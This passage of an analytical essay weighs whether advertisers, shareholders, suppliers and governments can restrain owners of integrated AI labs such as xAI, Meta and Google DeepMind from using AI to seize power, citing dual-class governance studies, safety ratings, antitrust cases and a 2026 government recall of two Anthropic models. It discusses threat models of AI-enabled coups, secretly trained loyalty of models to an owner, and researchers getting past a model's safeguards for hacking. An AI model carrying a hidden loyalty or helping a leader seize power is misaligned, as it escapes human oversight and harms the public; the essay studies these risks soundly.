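He had begun to change course before the letter. In September he told employees that Meta would freeze hiring and restructure further, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Shareholder Urges Job Cuts, Metaverse Spending Reduction*. When he announced the layoffs, he said he had wrongly expected the pandemic's surge in online business to last. A manager with no outside shareholders might have cut jobs for the same reason.

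The falling share price probably made the cuts larger and faster, partly because Meta pays its employees in shares. It spent about $12 billion on this pay in 2022, which is 37.5 million shares at $320 each but 133 million at $90, or about 5% of the company every year. Meta could pay more in cash, employ fewer people, or issue that many shares, which would dilute everyone's stake and Zuckerberg's votes. Staff whose shares had lost most of their value also had more reason to leave. Zuckerberg has not said how much this influenced him, but a share price can affect an owner in this way even when shareholders cannot dismiss him.

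Investors had much less success when they became alarmed about AI spending. Meta's shares fell 11% on 30 October 2025, the day after the company said its spending would grow notably faster in 2026. Meta later planned capital expenditure for 2026 of about twice the $72 billion it spent in 2025.

One reason for the difference is that Meta's revenue was falling in 2022 but growing quickly in 2025 and 2026. Its share price also fell much less in the later period. Zuckerberg may also believe in AI as firmly as he believed in the metaverse, which he kept funding at the worst point of 2022. Payment Expert's *Time to get fit* (2022) reported that Gerstner himself had wanted Meta to spend less on virtual worlds so that it could concentrate on its main business and AI.

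Zuckerberg might still pull back on AI if Meta's share price fell by three quarters again, but a restraint that works only after such a fall leaves him a great deal of freedom.

### Secret or sudden conduct

Advertisers, governments and shareholders objected to what they could see, such as posts, pictures and published accounts. Visibility mattered in Grok's case, where by 14 January X had restricted the account that posted images in public, but the app and website were still making them in private eight days later. Outsiders would have even less to notice if an owner secretly trained a model to be loyal to him.

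They would also have less time to react. Grok posted millions of images before X imposed its first limit, and more than a year passed between the peak of Meta's share price and the dismissals. Lost advertising revenue takes months to weaken a company that can borrow, so it would be too slow to stop an attempt that needs only a few weeks.

On the other hand, partners' mild response to offensive posts and wasteful spending is weak evidence of how they would respond to a coup attempt. Disney could protect its brand by advertising elsewhere, so it didn't need to try to bring X down. Apple could get a stricter app without removing it. If either company had good evidence that Musk was trying to overthrow a government, it would have far stronger reasons to act and might do much more. The same is true of his lenders and suppliers.

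Suppliers may also have made threats that nobody has reported. Apple's threat to Musk's lab stayed secret for about three months, until NBC News obtained the company's letter to the senators. But a private threat works only if the owner wants to keep what the partner can take away, and Musk had shown with X's advertisers that he would sometimes rather lose revenue than give in.

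## Comparisons across companies: founder control, internal funding and AI safety practice

X's advertisers and Meta's shareholders faced two unusually stubborn owners, so their experience may reveal little about founders in general. Comparisons of hundreds of companies with special voting shares suggest that owners whose votes far exceed their economic stakes are less attentive to outside investors, though some economists dispute this. Researchers who grade AI labs on safety give Anthropic and OpenAI better grades than labs inside conglomerates, but independent labs as a group lose most of that advantage when smaller ones are included.

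### How dual-class companies treat their investors

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, compiled a list of American companies with dual-class shares. Because insiders (directors and officers) at these companies hold different percentages of the votes and the equity, the economists could estimate how each affects a company's value. Companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity, and less when they held more of the votes.

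Founders who choose extra votes may run unusual companies, and those differences, rather than the votes, may explain the lower value. Gompers and colleagues tried to account for this by predicting which companies would have dual-class shares from characteristics that should not affect their value directly. The estimates stayed about the same but became less certain.

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, used the same list to study what insiders did with the money. They followed 503 companies between 1995 and 2003. On average, insiders held 66.8% of the votes and 39.4% of the equity. The authors estimated how much shareholders gained when a company ended the year with an extra dollar of cash, and found that they gained less where insiders' share of the votes (*v*) was larger relative to their economic share (*e*). Compared with a company where the two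 are equal, the dollar loses about

0.037 × (*v*/*e* − 1) dollars

of its value. Zuckerberg's 60.6% of the votes and 13.4% of the equity give a ratio of about 4.5, so the formula takes 13 cents off an extra dollar at Meta. For SpaceX the reduction is about 3 cents, because Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, put Musk's share at a little over 80% of the votes and about 42% of the equity after the stock market listing.

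The figure for Meta is very rough because three quarters of the companies in the sample had ratios below 2.4, and the estimate is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. But Masulis and colleagues found the same pattern in other decisions. Where the gap between votes and equity was wider, chief executives received more excess pay, and large increases in capital expenditure added less value for shareholders.

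Their result on takeovers is the most relevant to the deterrent argument. When a company's share price falls after it announces an acquisition, investors are in effect showing managers that they dislike the deal. Managers whose voting power exceeded their equity stake by a wider margin were less likely to call off such deals. SpaceX likewise kept spending heavily on AI after its shares fell in August 2026.

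A little algebra shows why a small stake might make an owner less careful. Suppose a decision is worth *B* to the owner personally and costs the company *C*. The owner comes out ahead whenever

*B* > *e* × *C*,

so a dollar of private benefit can justify up to 1/*e* dollars of damage to the company. That is about $2.40 for Musk and $7.50 for Zuckerberg. If Zuckerberg sold half his economic stake under Meta's new share plan, it would be about $15. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made a similar argument in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), warning that the costs to other investors escalate as the controlling owner's stake shrinks. They read companies' governance documents and found that most dual-class companies would let the owner keep control with less than 10% of the equity.

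Extra votes also seem to do more harm as a company ages. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that dual-class companies were worth more than similar companies when they first listed, but the advantage disappeared within six to nine years. Kim and Michaely found that older dual-class companies fell behind companies with one class of shares in profit margins, innovation and output per worker. Google listed in 2004 and Facebook in 2012, so both have been public for well over nine years.

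Kim and Michaely consider most sunset clauses ineffective. They suggest ending the extra votes when a company reaches a certain age, or letting ordinary shareholders decide periodically whether to keep them. The clause Zuckerberg rejected at Meta would not have done either.

### The case for founder control

Adams and Ferreira are much less convinced that extra votes do harm. In an earlier survey, they found that the results depended heavily on how researchers measured the gap between votes and equity. After reviewing newer studies, they still call the evidence on company value inconclusive.

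Adams and Ferreira also assembled data on 3,290 American companies that listed between 2000 and 2025. The proportion with dual-class shares, which carry unequal votes, rose from about 10% to about 35%, mostly because of technology companies led by their founders. If founders used their extra votes to keep their jobs, chief executives of dual-class companies should stay longer than others, but Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that they do. They do not claim to have isolated the cause of the pattern they describe. An average over thousands of companies is also weak evidence about owners with majorities as secure as Musk's or Zuckerberg's.

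Their main argument for extra votes is that a founder with a good but unpopular idea may need protection from impatient investors. But extra votes also protect founders with bad ideas, so a company needs some way to replace a founder who turns out to be wrong. Dual-class shares might help with this too. In a model by Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner, a founder knows more than any buyer about what her company is worth, and can use this to hold out for a high price. If every share has one vote, a buyer who wants control must also buy a large part of the company, and the two may never agree on what it is worth. With dual-class shares, the buyer can gain control with fewer shares, so the two have less to negotiate over.

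This reasoning assumes that the founder wants only money from the company. A founder who planned to use the company's AI to take over a country would value control so highly that probably no buyer could pay enough for it.

Musk has said that he wants shareholders to have less power to remove him. At Tesla, where each share has one vote, he said in 2025 that he did not "feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted" because of recommendations from ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise shareholders on how to vote. Adams and Ferreira quote the remark to show how much is now at stake in a technical debate about share classes. The remark is not evidence of a plan to seize power, since a founder who feared that careless successors would misuse the robots might say the same thing.

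### When the parent company loses money

A lab inside a conglomerate can avoid outside investors only as long as its parent has money to give it. In *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997), Owen Lamont tested how far a subsidiary's budget depends on its parent's finances, using the events of 1986, when oil prices roughly halved. He looked at businesses that oil companies owned in other industries, where cheap oil had not made investment less worthwhile. The oil companies still cut investment in them significantly more than was typical of those industries. Most of the cuts fell on businesses that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before.

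Google's advertising helps to pay for Google DeepMind's research, so a slump in advertising could cut the lab's budget even if the research was going well. Advertisers therefore have some indirect influence over the lab, despite having no dealings with it.

But the oil companies' subsidiaries lost funding because of a price unrelated to their own behaviour. An AI lab's funding would likewise depend on its parent's fortunes, whether the lab was careful or dangerous. Owners also choose what to cut, so a determined one can depart from the usual pattern that Lamont found, as Zuckerberg did in 2022 when he spared Meta's heavily subsidised metaverse project.

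### Safety grades for five labs

If depending on outsiders makes a lab behave better, Anthropic and OpenAI should have better safety practices than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The indicators range from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts each graded the areas they knew best and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

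*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses only safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They gave firm commitments higher scores than statements that a company "may consider" something. The last column of the table shows their scores for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks those decisions.

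| Lab | Future of Life Institute grade, July 2026 | Score | SaferAI framework score, 2025 | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 20% | 11% |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 16% | 16% |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two dependent labs, take the top two places on both measures. On the institute's scale they average 2.47, against 1.33 for the other three. The difference is largest in risk governance, where they average 42% and the others 14%. Risk governance is also the part most relevant to a power grab, because it concerns whether anyone can stop the person in charge.

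Five labs are too few to prove much, however. If ownership had nothing to do with safety, each of the ten possible pairs of labs would be equally likely to take the top two places, so Anthropic and OpenAI would do so by chance one time in ten. The two ratings are also not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six areas.

### Does depending on outsiders explain the grades?

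Adding more labs is the simplest way to test the explanation. Mistral, a French developer outside any conglomerate, came last in the institute's index with 0.33. Including it lowers the dependent labs' average from 2.47 to 1.76, which removes more than half of their lead. In China, the independent developer Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to a conglomerate, scored 0.87.

NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported that Mistral told AFP the index did not suit its way of developing AI. Mistral publishes models for anyone to download, which makes misuse harder to prevent. But a leader cannot have exclusive access to a model that everyone can download, so a developer with a low grade may pose less danger of a power grab in that one respect.

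The gap almost disappears among the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. xAI counts as a dependent lab here because it was still raising its own money from investors when they assessed it. The five dependent labs, which also include Anthropic, OpenAI and two smaller developers, Magic (11%) and Cohere (8%), average 20%. The other seven frameworks come from companies with large businesses of their own, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and average 18%. That average falls to 17% without the Abu Dhabi group G42, which SaferAI had helped to write its framework.

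Magic and Cohere need investors at least as much as Anthropic does, so dependence on outsiders evidently does not produce a strong safety framework by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI may do well on safety because they are rich and attract attention from regulators, or because of the purposes they were founded for. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Anthropic wrote a public purpose into its legal structure.

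The institute's view of good governance also conflicts with the deterrent argument. One of its indicators is whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of short-term financial pressure. As evidence on Anthropic, the institute describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake and can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, the highest grade in that area. The reviewers may have given it credit for limiting investors' influence, so the grade is not good evidence that investors make labs safer.

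Labs with similar owners can also behave very differently. Google DeepMind's score is 1.36 points higher than xAI's, more than the 1.14-point gap between the dependent and integrated labs in the table. Musk has a much larger economic stake in his company than Zuckerberg has in Meta, yet xAI has the lower grade. A large stake gives an owner a reason to protect the company's value, but much of the harm from unsafe AI would fall on other people.

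Grades also change without a change in ownership. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reported that the first edition of the index, in 2024, gave Google DeepMind and OpenAI the same D+ but ranked Google DeepMind higher. OpenAI has since overtaken Google DeepMind. Meta rose from an F to a D+ while Zuckerberg kept his majority of the votes.

xAI offers a before-and-after comparison, because it joined SpaceX between two editions. In December 2025 it scored 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). By July 2026 it had dropped to 0.65, while none of the other four labs in the table had lost more than 0.07 points. This is what one would expect if joining a conglomerate made a lab less careful.

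The details suggest instead that xAI's scores fell because it did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, having answered the earlier ones. Its biggest falls were in governance and information sharing. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, and without xAI's answers the reviewers had less information about the lab. Grok's sexualised images cannot explain much of the change, because xAI already had an F for current harms in December. Musk also controlled the lab before and after the merger, so the comparison would not capture any effect of his control.

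More broadly, these ratings depend on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell a lab with poor safety practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to take companies' official reports as true. SaferAI's scores depend on written promises, which a company can break. Stelling and colleagues point out, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation it had promised.

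A separate rating of openness hardly distinguishes dependent labs from integrated ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models, on a scale of 0 to 100. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were in the middle group, which averaged 36. xAI was in the bottom group with Mistral. IBM, a large and long-established company, came first with 95.

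Outside pressure can also make labs less careful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models become too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A lab that must keep its customers and raise more money has a strong reason not to stop while its rivals continue, perhaps a stronger one than a lab with a rich parent has.

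Dependent labs have faced serious accusations too. OpenAI is defending lawsuits from families who say ChatGPT encouraged relatives to harm themselves before they died by suicide, and Google faces similar claims. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its model and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the model. Without that knowledge, Anthropic would find it hard to restrain such a customer.

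### What raters cannot observe

No rater has measured whether any lab's leader would be willing to seize power, and it is hard to see how one could. A leader who planned to do so could still publish safety tests, answer surveys and ban the public from using the lab's models for weapons, which would earn good ratings and help to avoid suspicion.

The ratings also omit some facts that raters could collect. The institute's evidence on company structure describes Google DeepMind and Meta as for-profit companies without mentioning who holds the votes. Neither rating has a separate score for whether one executive could use a model without safeguards or order staff to change what it is loyal to. Even OpenAI, the only company to explain how its outside testing relates to internal use, said that outsiders finished testing only after its staff had used the model widely for some time. The danger in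 the scenarios from *AI-Enabled Coups* begins during that period of internal use.

The institute's reviewers asked who could overrule the leaders on safety, and the answers were not encouraging for either kind of lab. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group. The reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a model's release against the executives' wishes, and Meta's framework gives the company's board no power over such decisions. They found no defined decision-maker and no oversight body at xAI.

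The institute's scores for whistleblowing policies may be its most useful, because a hidden loyalty would probably be discovered only if an employee reported it. The institute used published documents and survey answers to score the policies from 0 to 10. Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Google scored between the two dependent labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, so a conglomerate can evidently write a policy about as good as theirs.

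Employees may not trust the policy, though. The reviewers noted complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and an allegedly retaliatory dismissal at OpenAI. They were most critical of Meta, which had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company.

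## Government records: the state as customer, licensor and regulator

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful AI models within hours. No customer, lender or supplier is known to have done anything comparable to a leading lab. Governments can also cancel contracts, refuse licences and sue to break up a company, so they look like the strongest outside check on SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta, although they have had less success with these three groups. The US government needed SpaceX's rockets too much to cancel most of the company's contracts, and its cases against Google over search and against Meta have not forced either company to sell anything. Even the order against Anthropic would have let the company's American executives keep using the models internally.

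### What SpaceX needs from Washington

Federal agencies provided 20.9% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, according to *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (Phillips, 2026). That is about $3.9 billion. SpaceX warned investors that agencies can end a contract at any time, and can bar a company from future work if it breaks procurement or export rules.

The government matters less to SpaceX as a customer now that the company rents out computers on a large scale. Anthropic paid SpaceX more in the third quarter of 2026 than the federal government did in all of 2025. If federal spending has stayed at its 2025 level, it makes up about 7% of SpaceX's annualized third-quarter revenue.

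Licences are harder to replace than revenue. SpaceX cannot launch a rocket without approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Starlink generally cannot serve a country whose regulator denies it radio frequencies. After an accident, the FAA can ground that type of rocket until it is satisfied that the fault doesn't endanger the public. It has grounded Starship, the very large rocket that SpaceX is still testing, several times.

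Losing these licences would affect Musk's AI lab only indirectly. Starlink's profits help to pay for the lab's chips, but the data centres in Memphis and Southaven don't need FAA permission to run. This would change if SpaceX carried out its plan to put AI computers in orbit, on up to a million satellites. The lab would then need launch licences and radio frequencies to get more computing power, and officials could refuse both.

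### The threats of June 2025

Musk advised President Trump for the first months of 2025 and left on good terms at the end of May, but within days he was attacking the president's budget bill. On 5 June Trump wrote that ending Musk's government contracts and subsidies would save billions. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin to retire Dragon, which carried cargo to the International Space Station and was then the only American spacecraft taking astronauts there. Musk withdrew the threat that evening after a stranger on X urged both men to cool off for a couple of days, according to *Musk Threatens to Decommission Dragon Amid Feud with Trump*.

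The White House took longer to back down. It told the Pentagon and NASA to collect details of SpaceX's federal contracts, worth roughly $22 billion, to prepare for possible retaliation (Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*). Officials filled in "scorecards" listing each contract's value and whether a competitor could do the job better, according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration's Attempt To Cut Elon Musk's SpaceX Contracts Thwarted*. A White House official said the review covered other companies too. By July, officials had concluded that most of SpaceX's contracts were too important to cut (Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025)).

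Federal agencies had few alternatives to SpaceX. In 2025 it flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy launches in the main national security programme and all five American crew and cargo missions to the space station, according to *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (Washington Technology, 2026). The armed forces also rely on Starlink and on Starshield, its military version.

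Musk and the government depended on each other in the way Emerson described, and in the end he kept his contracts and the launches continued. SpaceX has since told investors that when launch capacity is short, it may put its own satellites ahead of additional government contracts, which could make the government's dependence on the company more of a problem.

The quarrel between Trump and Musk is weak evidence of what would happen in an emergency. Trump was angry about criticism of a bill, and officials had time to ask whether a competitor would do the work better. If they believed that Musk was attempting a coup, they could seize the launch sites and keep the engineers working. The president's threat to the contracts over a political disagreement is more worrying, because an owner who learns that contracts depend on staying friendly with the president has a reason to stay friendly, whatever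 his lab is doing.

Brazil depended less on SpaceX and went further. Its Supreme Court had ordered X to suspend several accounts after supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed Congress, the court and the presidential palace in 2023. Musk said he would defy the order. Brazil froze Starlink's assets in the country and eventually seized $3.3 million from Starlink and X, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). X complied with the order, even though the sum was small.

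### Antitrust cases against Google and Meta

Breaking up a group would be the most direct way to undo its vertical integration. The US government has tried to break up both Google and Meta.

A federal judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. In September 2025, he refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He ordered Google to give competing search engines some of its data and search results, and Google is appealing that order (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). He also barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or the Gemini app. Google may still share advertising revenue with Apple and others, but the government is asking the appeals court to stop this (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*).

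The ban on exclusive deals could help rival labs reach users, and the data could help them build better products. Neither remedy takes chips, data centres or researchers away from Google DeepMind. Academics, advocacy groups and competitors have told the appeals court that the remedies are modest and leave Google able to dominate AI as well as search (Koenig, 2026, *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*).

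Meta has done better in court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in 2020 to make it sell Instagram, bought in 2012, and WhatsApp, bought in 2014. In November 2025 a judge ruled that Meta had no monopoly, so it kept both (Verdict, *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*). Meta argues that it now has to compete with TikTok and YouTube. On appeal, the FTC says the judge should have considered whether Meta had a monopoly when the suit began, not at the time of trial (Koenig (2026), *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). If the FTC loses this point, a company may be able to avoid a break-up because the market changed while the case was in court.

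The appeals court will hear both cases in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Even if the FTC eventually won and Meta had to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, Meta would lose users and advertising income, but Zuckerberg would still be in charge of its AI lab and data centres. If Meta instead moved the apps into new companies with the same voting rules and gave its shareholders the shares, he would control those companies too.

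Fines have been small relative to Meta's spending. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million, about $234 million, over how it obtained consent to combine users' data. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Meta spends that much on data centres and equipment in about 15 hours.

### How the government stopped two models

The government moved much faster against Anthropic. On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply (Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). It could not check users' nationalities quickly, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening.

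Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which models already on the market could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and regards the facts as murky.

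Amazon's role is relevant to the deterrent argument because, as Anthropic's supplier and investor, it could have threatened to withhold services or funding. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took his concerns to the White House instead (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). A worried partner may find it easier to alert the government than to cut off a valuable customer. But Amazon also sells competing models, so officials could not assume it was neutral. Amazon had been able to test Fable 5, whereas no outsider could test a model that a conglomerate kept to itself.

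The Commerce Department used export law, which it had previously applied to AI mainly by restricting chip sales. Under these rules, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The head of the bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

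The Commerce Department cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person.

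Export law can also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. It was doubtful whether answering a user's question counted as releasing a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that users never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The Commerce Department could answer that a rival might ask a model enough questions to train a copy of it. But export rules already exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary programs from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

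One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers, but Anthropic had already complied with the order. An order with a doubtful legal basis was therefore enough to stop the models for almost three weeks. That is encouraging if the state needs to act quickly against a dangerous lab, but the state could also misuse this power.

On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious use. Mythos 5 remained limited to government-approved organisations.

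### Whether the order would reach internal use

The legal basis for such an order is strongest for a model's weights, since they are the technology itself. Rozenshtein noted that controlling the weights would hardly affect ordinary users, who never receive them, but would affect employees who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents. An order like June's would therefore partly bind a group that used a model only internally. The table shows how the June order's terms would apply to the people and systems that might use a model.

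| User of the model | Would the group need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Staff at an office or data centre abroad | Yes, at least for foreign staff or to send the weights there |
| Foreign engineers in the United States without permanent residence | Yes |
| American citizens and permanent residents working in the United States | No |
| A controlling owner who is an American citizen | No |
| AI agents running in the group's own American data centres | Probably not, unless they passed the technology to a foreign person |

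An order barring foreign staff from using a model would hurt Google DeepMind most, because many of its researchers work in London. SpaceX would have trouble too, since it told investors that much of the talent it wants to hire is international. The order would be a real obstacle while a lab needed its foreign staff. But Musk, Zuckerberg, Page and Brin are American citizens, and each could keep using the model with American employees. Once AI systems had replaced most of the researchers, the order would hinder the owner very little.

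Enforcing an order would also be harder at an integrated group. If Anthropic had refused to comply, officials could have asked its cloud suppliers for help. At a group that runs its own data centres, they would have to rely on the group's employees or enter the buildings. Employees would have a strong reason to cooperate, because deliberately breaking export law can lead to prison.

The government would first have to know that a dangerous model existed. Ten days before the order, Trump had directed agencies to set up a voluntary system in which companies share their most advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release. His executive order ruled out compulsory licensing, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. If a company never plans to release a model, there is no release date to trigger a review. It is unclear whether the system covers such models, because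 the administration had not published the details by mid-October (Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*).

### Anthropic's punishment and Grok's new customer

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when the June order arrived. Its contracts barred using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it refused to loosen those terms. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, the first time it had given an American firm that label.

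The courts have disagreed about the supply chain risk label. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A lab can therefore lose a customer for keeping the power to stop that customer misusing its AI.

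The Pentagon was friendlier to Musk's lab. In January 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would adopt Grok, while Indonesia and Malaysia were blocking the chatbot over sexualised images. It was evidently willing to buy from a lab whose safeguards had just failed in public. But the announcement came before the break with Anthropic, so it cannot have been a reward for replacing Anthropic, and the Pentagon had ordinary reasons to want several suppliers. In April, Google accepted terms allowing any lawful government use, which is better evidence that complying benefited labs commercially. Together, these decisions gave labs a commercial reason to impose fewer limits on the military, but no comparable reason to limit what their own leaders could do.

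A government that buys AI without restrictions might still stop a private owner from attempting a coup, because it would be protecting its own power. The designation shows how the Pentagon treats a supplier that refuses its demands, but it is much weaker evidence of how the Pentagon would treat a supplier that plotted against it.

### Can the state be trusted as the check?

One argument for relying on the state is that, unlike an investor or a supplier, it can search offices, seize computers and arrest people. Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders, but he still had to settle with 52 attorneys general. Another is that a government has more to lose from a coup than any advertiser does, so it is more likely to act on good evidence. On this view, outside commercial partners matter mostly as witnesses who need only notice something and report it, as Amazon did.

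The government may, however, be on the owner's side. Musk has worked in the White House, and SpaceX told investors that its government business depends partly on which party is in power. The Pentagon needs his rockets and uses his chatbot. An official who suspected him would have to persuade superiors who might value those services, or his political support, more than the warning. A head of state planning a coup would also want a cooperative lab, and an owner with chips, data centres and satellites would have more to offer than a lab that rented them.

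The government's methods in 2026 make this danger harder to dismiss. Before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, Heath (2026) argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June executive order rests on broad presidential discretion and avoids ordinary rule-making. The department then decided company by company who could use Mythos 5, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. An administration with this much freedom can be strict with a lab it dislikes and lenient with an ally. By limiting a powerful model to users it has chosen, it can also create some of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

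Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks. He wanted outside experts to assess those risks, and protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Under those conditions, an owner would gain less from friendship with the president.

Courts, US states and foreign governments can also act independently of the president. Judges in California ruled against the Pentagon, state attorneys general took action against Meta, and Brazil's Supreme Court acted against Musk without asking Washington. An owner would find it hard to win over all of them. But Brazil can freeze only an owner's assets in Brazil, and a state court may need weeks to hear a case. The courts and states would threaten an owner allied with the president mainly if they learned of the plan early and federal officials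 and soldiers then obeyed the judges.
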